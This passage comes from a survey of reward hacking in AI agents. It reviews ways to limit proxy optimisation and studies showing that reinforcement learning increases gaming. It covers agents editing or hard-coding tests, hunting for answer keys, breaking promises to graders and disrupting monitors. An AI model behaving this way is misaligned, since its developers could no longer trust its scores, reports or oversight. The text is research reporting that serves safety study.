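Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true performance without bound if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring text and found none that would raise the average reward much at a low KL divergence. But they doubt that real errors are independent of the goal, and future rewards may have heavier tails.

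Capping the reward removes the danger from extreme scores but not from ordinary exploits. The drawback is that all outputs scoring above the cap receive the same reward, regardless of their differences.

### Stopping early with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy so that the true reward never falls, provided developers can put an upper limit on how much the two rewards disagree. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward function is then a direction in this space, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. The limit developers must supply is *θ*, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

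Training should stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin *θ* × (size of the proxy reward),

where the size is the length of the proxy's direction. Progress slows when the agent runs into a constraint and has to trade one thing for another. Once it is slow enough, at least one possible true reward within the angle *θ* would fall if training continued.

The earlier coding agent, which divides limited time between bug fixes (*x*) and documentation (*y*), is a simplified example. The angle between the true reward, *x* + *y*, and the proxy, *x*, is 45°, so the threshold is 0.71. At first, the proxy gains 1 per unit of movement. Once the agent reaches its limit at (0.87, 0.5), the proxy gains only 0.5 per unit, which is below the threshold, so training stops exactly where the true reward peaks.

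The rule is conservative because it is meant to prevent a loss under every true reward within the angle. If developers cared much less about documentation, and the true reward were *x* + 0.2*y*, the same stopping point would give a true reward of 0.97, although further training could have reached 1.02.

In simulations on small artificial environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost 10–44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It suits cases where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements. If the estimate is too low, the rule no longer guarantees that true reward won't fall. Visit counts are also hard to estimate for agents that can encounter vast numbers of situations.

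### Combining several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, an approach studied in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Suppose three models score an accurate answer 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and a flattering one 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3. The flattering answer has the higher average, 0.73 to 0.70, but the accurate one wins if developers use the lowest score. Using the lowest score is more cautious, but it can also reject a good answer that one model misjudges.

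An ensemble needs no extra information about the goal, but its members must make different mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the errors average out to zero, training on a large enough ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward. If all the models score flattery too highly, adding more of them doesn't help.

When Wolf and colleagues averaged reward models from successive rounds, ensembles of smaller models did no better than the latest model alone, but ensembles of models about twice as large came close to the results of pooling all the data. Running several models also takes more computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever models or human judges disagree, so it too depends on disagreement being a sign of error.

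### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to have a correlation of *r* with the true reward in the situations a reference policy visits. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But an agent controlling some of the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast while other drivers waited indefinitely.

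If *G* is the gain in true reward over the reference policy and *g* the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

*G* ≥ (1/*r*) ( *g* − √( (1 − *r*²) *χ*² ) ).

The chi-squared divergence, *χ*², measures how far the agent's visit counts have moved from those of the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.375. If the agent raises its proxy gain to 1.1 by increasing the divergence to 4, the lower limit falls to −0.125, so the agent may be doing worse than the reference policy on the true goal.

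This differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. Visit counts include the situations that an agent's actions lead to, whereas the usual penalty compares only the actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller insulin doses stayed close to the reference policy's actions but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared divergence also penalises rare behaviour more heavily when it becomes much more common. If an action becomes 1,000 times as common, its contribution to the average is 999, compared with log 1,000, or 6.9, for KL.

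The table shows true reward in five environments, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no limit | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
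| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

The chi-squared penalty beat the reference policy in every environment, but by widely varying amounts. It achieved 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where good policies were probably far from the reference. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Developers without access to the true reward would have to choose the strength by estimating *r*. For single chatbot answers, visit counts and action probabilities are equivalent, so the distinction matters mainly for agents that work over many steps.

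### Training against every plausible goal

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but consider every true reward consistent with it. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these. In the same units as before, the worst possible true gain is

*r g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √( *χ*² − *g*² ).

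Subtracting *g*² removes the penalty on the part of the agent's movement that directly raises the proxy. In the example with a proxy gain of 0.9, this raises the guaranteed true gain from 0.375 under the earlier formula to 0.46.

Across five environments, their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and their average reward was higher and more stable over a wide range of correlations. Developers still have to choose *r*, and a low value reduces performance if the proxy is accurate. The correlation also provides no information about situations that the reference policy never visits. The worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad, so the agent has to avoid those situations, even if they contain a better way of doing the job.

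If developers know which features the true reward depends on, but not their weights, a variant of the method can use that knowledge. The variant also shows which weights would make the agent perform worst, and so which part of the proxy most needs checking.

Developers could correct the proxy instead of limiting the agent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method in which people compare attempts by an agent trained on the proxy with attempts by a reference policy. The method uses these comparisons to learn a correction that mainly lowers the reward for steps the proxy overrates, then retrains the agent and repeats the process. In the paper's tests, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and the reference policy did not have to perform well. The method needs people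 who can tell which of two complete attempts is better, which is hard when an exploit looks like good work.

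## What agents learn when training rewards gaming

An agent that earns rewards through exploits may learn to look for exploits in unfamiliar tasks, or to deceive people in situations that have nothing to do with scores. There is good evidence that training on rewards can make agents game more, even on tasks they never trained on. Experiments have had mixed results on whether it also leads to deception and sabotage.

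### Exploit rates in thirteen models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts when an honest solution is available. Each task involves building a data pipeline, investigating faults in logs, speeding up code, or reconstructing missing records. The agent has a command line and Python, and its instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. It does some tasks separately and others in chains, where each task needs the output of the one before.

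One program checks the answer by recomputing it on hidden data. Another searches the log of the agent's actions for six kinds of exploit: using leaked information, tampering with the evaluation, faking or skipping required steps, matching the format a checker expects without supplying the required content, tailoring work to the visible checks, and disrupting the grading. An attempt can therefore be correct and still count as an exploit. A manual review of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged attempts found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

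The 13 models, the newest from late 2025, had exploit rates from zero (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 11.8%, compared with 0.9% for the older GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering.

The comparison most relevant to training is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which had an exploit rate of 0.6%. The two models share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on demonstrations and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The sample sizes imply about 275 scored results per model, so V3 used roughly 2 exploits and R1-Zero 38. That gap is too large to be chance, but smaller differences in the benchmark are less reliable. For instance, V3's listed rates on individual kinds of work are 0.4–0.8%, but the stated sample sizes allow at most 95 results for each, so even one exploit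 would put the rate above 1%.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because V3 is not an earlier version of R1-Zero. V3's demonstrations may have taught it to do tasks as asked, so the gap could come from those demonstrations, from R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, or from both. Thaman therefore describes the comparison as observational.

At OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the models in the benchmark that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher rates of gaming, but they also differ from the other models in ability and training data. Anthropic's pair shows that gaming can also decline in newer models, since the rate was 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and zero for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

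### Harder tasks and better defences

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with two to ten times as much data, added decoys, and tighter limits on time and memory. The opportunities for exploits stayed the same. A successful honest attempt took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
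| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically significant individually, but the overall pattern is significant. It also fits the earlier calculation, in which exploits came to dominate on a hard task because honest success was rare. Rates also rose sharply in chains of five tasks, the shortest chains to include a task whose result the agent couldn't check for itself.

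Thaman made the environment harder to exploit by restricting access to files, protecting the parts of the system involved in grading, tightening the checks on outputs, and verifying each step. Across all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The agents could evidently do most of this work without exploits. However, the detection rules cover only known kinds of exploit, so the true exploit rates may be higher.

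### Models before and after reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, come closer to a before-and-after test. They built eight settings, three of which involve code. In one, a model answers customers' questions and is supposed to send each customer a link for rating its service. They measure gaming by how much more often the model omits the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, the model has to record the day's sales and can reach its quota only by including invalid ones.

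The tests covered four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was the first with further training, which included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. For a model that started at a rate of 20%, those increases would mean new rates of 26.4% and 54%.

The smallest increase was in a pair of OLMo models. The earlier OLMo model had already trained on the written reasoning of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it may have learned some gaming from them. Its further training also included DPO, the method that learns directly from people's choices, so reinforcement learning was not the only change. In each of the other three pairs, the increase was at least 56%.

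Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest the difference may reflect the large share of coding tasks in the training. Part of the rise comes from greater ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to game them.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) controlled the models' training and measured gaming at three stages: before training, after supervised training on synthetic examples, and after reinforcement learning in an environment built for studying reward hacking. The measurements used HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gaming rate rose from 3% before training to 38% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B gives clearer evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because its rate was still 3% after supervised training and then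 rose to 17%. The exploits available on HumanEval differed from those in the training environment, so the models had learned something more general than a specific exploit.

### A visible score and a hidden one

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied the change in a much simpler setting. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small map-based puzzles from 2017, so that a language model could read each map as text and choose its moves. In some puzzles, the agent trains on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. One of these, Boat Race, resembles CoastRunners. The agent is supposed to complete laps but can collect points by stepping back and forth over a single tile.

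Before training, four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights scored badly on both the observed reward and the hidden reward, which measures performance on the intended task. The gap between the two rewards was not as large as it became after training. After training with GRPO, the two largest models earned an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race but a hidden reward near 0, when completing laps would have earned about 50. In another puzzle, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, although the designers never want it to take the shortcut. The largest model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one. It had also improved at the intended task, but by less than its observed reward suggested.

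Çağatan and Zhao attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. The models could read the map well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so they never completed a lap that training could reinforce. More precise credit for individual steps, longer records of past moves, and a bonus for more varied choices all failed to help. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the exploit.

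The prompts never told the agents what the designers wanted, which probably made the failure more likely. In a separate test without training, telling a larger Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden reward in Boat Race from −9 to 22. Another version of that model, which reasons at length before acting, scored 48 without that instruction.

### Exploits in large training runs

Similar problems occur when developers train coding agents for practical use. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early run in which agents recovered reference solutions from files left in their environment. They did this in 12.33% of attempts at one group of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts in that group that earned a reward. An attempt with an exploit was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one without. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

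Blocking known exploits may not be enough, because agents can find new ones during training. Coding tasks taken from GitHub sometimes contain later versions of the project, including the fix the agent is supposed to write. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that many new ways of gaming emerged late in reinforcement learning. Rogero adds that when the developers blocked certain actions, the agents tried other commands. An improved blocker effectively eliminated the behaviour, judging by the developers' manual inspection of attempts.

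The developers also plotted scores on SWE-bench Verified throughout training, with and without a blocker. Rogero cites these curves as evidence that successful gaming during training reinforces the tendency to game. But the scores combine honest and dishonest successes, so the emergence of new exploits is more direct evidence.

### From gaming to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more serious effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Models that learned to game coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds that the training never included. Earlier work had found it in models trained to write insecure code.

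*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes how Anthropic first made sure that the models knew about certain exploits. One version of the experiment described the exploits in the prompt, while the other trained the models on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that explained how they worked. In both versions, the models then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where the exploits could earn rewards. Anthropic then ran six tests for wider misbehaviour, including whether a model would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

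According to Rogero, models that learned to game their training rewards deceived, interfered with monitors and sabotaged safety research drastically more. Anthropic then trained the models on human feedback, which removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested such a model only in conversation could wrongly conclude that the training had fixed it.

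Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar but much weaker pattern in GPT-4o trained on insecure code. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, after which it almost never gave misaligned answers to standard questions. When they asked for answers in a format that resembled the original coding data, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time.

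### Two attempts with other models

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's experiment in March 2026 with publicly available models and tools. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models, ranging from 7 to 120 billion weights, on competitive programming problems with three known exploits. When prompts described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to game the tasks under most settings. When the models learned about the exploits only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to game the tasks and neither GPT-OSS model did.

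The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The table shows the share of misaligned responses in the Olmo runs that used synthetic documents. The two runs of each model differed only in their random starting point.

| Model and run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | General questions | Questions about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 3.5% | 7.5% |
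| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Most of the effect comes from the test about framing a colleague. Even the 7B model's high rates on that test are hard to interpret, because a comparison model trained with the exploits disabled also became slightly more misaligned.

In another experiment, in mid-2026, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks, using only reinforcement learning and no documents or prompts describing the exploits. The models discovered exploits and gamed several unfamiliar tasks more often, though they missed obvious opportunities on others. Their scores on Anthropic's six tests of wider misbehaviour stayed close to zero, except on a monitoring test that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed even before training.

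### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is how the models learned about the exploits. A model that has read documents about reward hacking may already connect it with other kinds of wrongdoing, so learning to hack rewards could strengthen those behaviours too. Reading the documents may also cause some misbehaviour directly. Anthropic found no such increase before reinforcement learning, but Golechha and colleagues found one in two of their four models.

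Documents can't be the whole explanation, because some misbehaviour also appeared when only a prompt described the exploits. Such a prompt might still have a similar effect by presenting gaming as forbidden. The researchers who used reinforcement learning alone tested this by adding a prompt partway through training that strongly condemned gaming. Gaming fell briefly and then recovered, while wider misbehaviour barely changed. But these models had already learned to game, so the prompt might have had a different effect if it had been there from the start.

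The models themselves may also matter. Golechha and colleagues suggest that Claude may associate gaming with immorality more strongly than open models do, or have a stronger sense of its own identity. A model with a consistent identity might generalise from behaving badly to being a bad model. These experiments did not test this explanation. GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 can still develop emergent misalignment, as both did after supervised training on insecure code.

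Golechha and colleagues also proposed that a greater variety of exploits would cause more misalignment, because a model couldn't just memorise a few tricks. The experiment with reinforcement learning alone used more varied exploits but produced less misalignment. This counts against the idea but doesn't refute it, because other parts of the method changed too.

The KL penalty is another possible explanation. In some runs with a penalty, models gamed the tests while describing an honest attempt to solve the problem in their written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues saw less misbehaviour beyond the gaming itself in these cases, and suggest that the models may have memorised the exploits without reasoning about them. But the evidence is thin. For Olmo 7B with prompts, the overall misalignment score was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with the strongest one in that comparison. The absence of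 a penalty also can't explain why the models trained by reinforcement learning alone stayed close to zero.

Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. Golechha and colleagues found that Anthropic's original judging instructions often counted confused or meaningless answers from smaller models as misaligned. They switched to a stricter judge and dropped two of the six tests. These changes make their rates hard to compare with Anthropic's, but don't explain the differences among their own models.

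### Telling the model that gaming is allowed

Anthropic also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model during training that gaming is acceptable, then remove this instruction before using the model. With this permission, the model can be rewarded for gaming without also being rewarded for disobedience. It still learns to game, but it may be less likely to misbehave in other ways.

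According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic found that inoculation prompting substantially reduced the wider misalignment. Rogero notes that the reason it works is poorly understood, and that Anthropic recommends it as one defence among several.

Golechha and colleagues did not clearly reproduce the benefit of inoculation prompts. They trained Olmo 7B with six different instructions about gaming, and the model learned to game with all of them. It learned soonest when the prompt encouraged gaming and latest when the prompt forbade it. On the tests about monitors and colleagues, the model misbehaved most with inoculation prompts. The researchers describe this result as less clear than Anthropic's. These runs also used a KL penalty, which may have reduced misbehaviour overall.

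A known weakness is that later prompts can bring the suppressed behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model seemed well behaved without a system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and one trained on secure code did not react this way to the same instructions.

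In another of their experiments, the training data included 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of responses when a question used the same format as the training data. With the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of responses. But adding the instruction back after training raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, brought the behaviour back at substantial rates. A different inoculation prompt worked much better.

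These experiments used supervised training on ready-made examples, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself. When given the exact inoculation prompt again, the model gave misaligned responses 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. It gave none when the prompt was similar or opposite. Training on a model's own answers also reduced misaligned responses in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced them as well. Inoculation may therefore be more reliable in Anthropic's setting, where the training data probably includes both the model's own attempts and written reasoning, but these results give no reason to expect it to be complete.

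*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than comparisons of the text alone, so it might help developers decide which prompts to test.

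*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a newer variant with the same weakness, in which an invented word marks the context where misbehaviour belongs. Every tested prompt that contained the word increased misalignment, and prompts that negated it often did too.

### Whether o3 learned to follow the grader

A model can also do what its grader rewards without using an exploit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from gaming, since a model may repeat a familiar exploit without any idea of a grader. A reward-seeking model will behave well as long as it thinks good behaviour earns the reward, so ordinary tests can't identify it when the grader rewards what the developers want.

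The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader prefers a certain coding style, *f*, and users prefer the alternative. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

(rate of *f* when the grader prefers it) − (rate of *f* when users prefer it).

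If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The claims about the grader and users must conflict because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same style. The model is less likely to recognise the claims as a test if it reads them in training documents than if it reads them in a prompt.

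Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints of o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The influence of those three relative to one another changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main evaluations and less certain on the other two.

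They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed that tool to complete its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while leaders demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| o3 checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
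|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, either the grader or the leadership demanded honesty, but the late checkpoint usually kept its promise only when the grader did. Before reading any of the documents, it had already broken the promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so the documents didn't make it more dishonest. It became honest only when it believed the grader would reward honesty. A second test, about falsifying records, showed the same pattern.

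Training that rewards gaming seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned during reinforcement learning to change the tests used to grade them. On short programming tasks, the average grader gap for one coding style was 33 points for the original GPT-OSS-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to change its tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The synthetic documents never mentioned the exploits, so the models had learned something more general than how to edit tests.

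Reward-seeking could help explain why gaming sometimes spreads without obvious malice. A model that mainly pursues a high score has no reason to sabotage anything unless sabotage raises its score. This would fit the results for models trained by reinforcement learning alone, which showed almost no misbehaviour on tests without a clear or guessable reward. But such a model would also have little reason to stay honest if it predicted that dishonesty would raise its score.

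The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model family, and the checkpoints are not the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. The tasks were mostly short, and training on synthetic documents could have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues checked whether the increase occurred because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, but neither adequately explained it.

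## How agents game the tests that measure them

An agent can game a test it never trained on. If it passes tasks by looking up the answers, its score no longer measures whether it can do the work, and developers who rely on that score may release the wrong version of the agent.

In November 2025 NIST said that, for measurement purposes, a model cheats on an evaluation when its solution violates the evaluator's intent. The model need not have broken an explicit rule, and NIST doesn't try to establish whether it understood that the solution was off limits. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent can work out a fix for a bug, and the agent finds the project's published fix online and copies it. The pass is invalid, even though a human programmer might sensibly do the same. It also makes comparisons unfair, because models that solve the task as intended score lower.

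NIST treats a model's willingness to break its instructions as a separate question that is important for real use. Answering it requires evidence that the instructions were clear. Rogero reproduces a METR experiment from 2025 in which 80% of attempts involved reward hacking under the original prompt. The rate was also 80% with "Please do not cheat" in the prompt, and 95% with a request to use methods the task's designer had probably intended. Misunderstanding can't easily explain the last two figures.

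Other results are more ambiguous. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. The agents that cheated all violated the evaluator's intent, but some may have taken the instruction as permission.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

The most direct way to detect gaming is to make tests impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the task description. The "one-off" version makes a single expected value wrong, for example by requiring a function to return 3 for an input where it should return 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input.

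Under the instructions, the agent must not change the tests, and must stop and explain if a test contradicts the description. Any pass therefore breaks the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats. A language model wrote the altered tests. For problems from SWE-bench, the researchers kept a task only if both the original human fix and an empty patch failed its altered tests.

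GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, while others hard-coded the expected answers, wrote functions that gave a different answer when called again, or returned objects that counted as equal to anything.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one, while o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest prompt. When agents working on conflicting SWE-bench tasks could hand a faulty task to a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, though this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. A different prompt could therefore change how models rank.

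*ImpossibleBench* also counts only successful gaming, so an agent that tries to rig the tests and fails gets the same score as one that honestly reports the contradiction. In the one-off version, an agent might take the test as a correction to a mistaken description. That may partly explain why GPT-5 passed more of these tasks, although a single wrong value is also easier to satisfy than a contradiction. Because the tasks have no honest solution, the results don't show how often an agent games tasks it could solve properly.

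### Comparing visible tests with hidden ones

On ordinary tasks, developers can show the agent one set of tests and keep another hidden. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately. The hidden tests combine the same features as a user would, without requiring anything beyond the written specification. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test runs a query that does all three.

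The measure is the gap

Δ = (visible tests passed) − (hidden tests passed),

with both expressed as shares. A program that passes all 59 visible tests and 60 of 93 hidden ones has a gap of about 35 percentage points.

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. Claude Code's gaps averaged roughly 43–48 points under each of the three search methods used to control its revisions. Gaps also grew with program size. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups the worst cases got worse.

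Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs, which is plainly gaming. But they also found programs whose features worked alone but failed together because the parts didn't share data. An agent that tried hard to build a working database but connected its parts incorrectly would leave the same gap. Their results are good evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of large programs, but weaker evidence about how often agents game the tests.

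The gap can also be zero even when an agent has gamed the tests. For example, an agent that copied a finished program from the internet might pass both sets of tests.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tests. Software can detect when an agent uses one, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions or infer gaming from a difference in scores. But agents may find other loopholes that the software wasn't built to detect.

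### Reading what the agent did

Evaluators can also find exploits nobody planned for by reading complete records of attempts. There are too many records for people to read them all, so a language model usually searches them first. NIST had people check every case of successful cheating it reported from such a search. This check removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the model overlooked, and NIST warns that some may remain.

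Zhong and colleagues could estimate how much cheating a reviewing model misses, because their tasks were impossible to pass without cheating. Reviewing models caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. If a reviewing model catches 65% of cheating, raises no false alarms and flags 20% of an agent's passes, about 31% of all the agent's passes came from cheating.

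Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

Estimates of how often agents cheat differ widely between reviews of similar tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), published by the security company Dreadnode, reports an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When agents weren't told not to cheat, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but the pass rate without cheating was 26.1%, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Kouremetis contrasts this with NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

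Kouremetis's figure is a share of passes, whereas NIST's is a share of all logs, so the nearest equivalent from the new audit is 41.5 − 26.1, or 15.4% of attempts. That is still about 50 times as high as NIST's figure. NIST reused logs it had collected for other purposes, so differences in models and internet access could explain some of the gap. The reviewers may also have differed in how thoroughly they searched.

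### What gaming did to published scores in 2026

By 2026, gaming was frequent enough to change how evaluators interpreted leading models' results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as tests of public models. Rogero quotes its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The agent tried various ways to get the grading material. The 80% figure covers attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, so it doesn't show how much cheating raised the score.

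METR's agreements let any company leave the project without public notice, and METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. These limits matter less for a finding this unflattering than for anything the report leaves out.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Rogero, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. On one task it used intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden code describing the expected answer. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's capabilities. When an agent cheats this often, its score depends heavily on how the evaluator counts the affected attempts. If they count as successes, the agent gets credit for work it didn't do, but treating them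 as failures assumes it couldn't have done the work without cheating.

Anthropic found a rarer but more elaborate case in March, when it investigated Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The agent sometimes worked out which benchmark its question came from and looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and 16 failed ones. Two extra correct answers hardly change the score on a benchmark with more than a thousand questions, but they show that an agent with internet access can undermine a test even if the answers never leaked into its training data.

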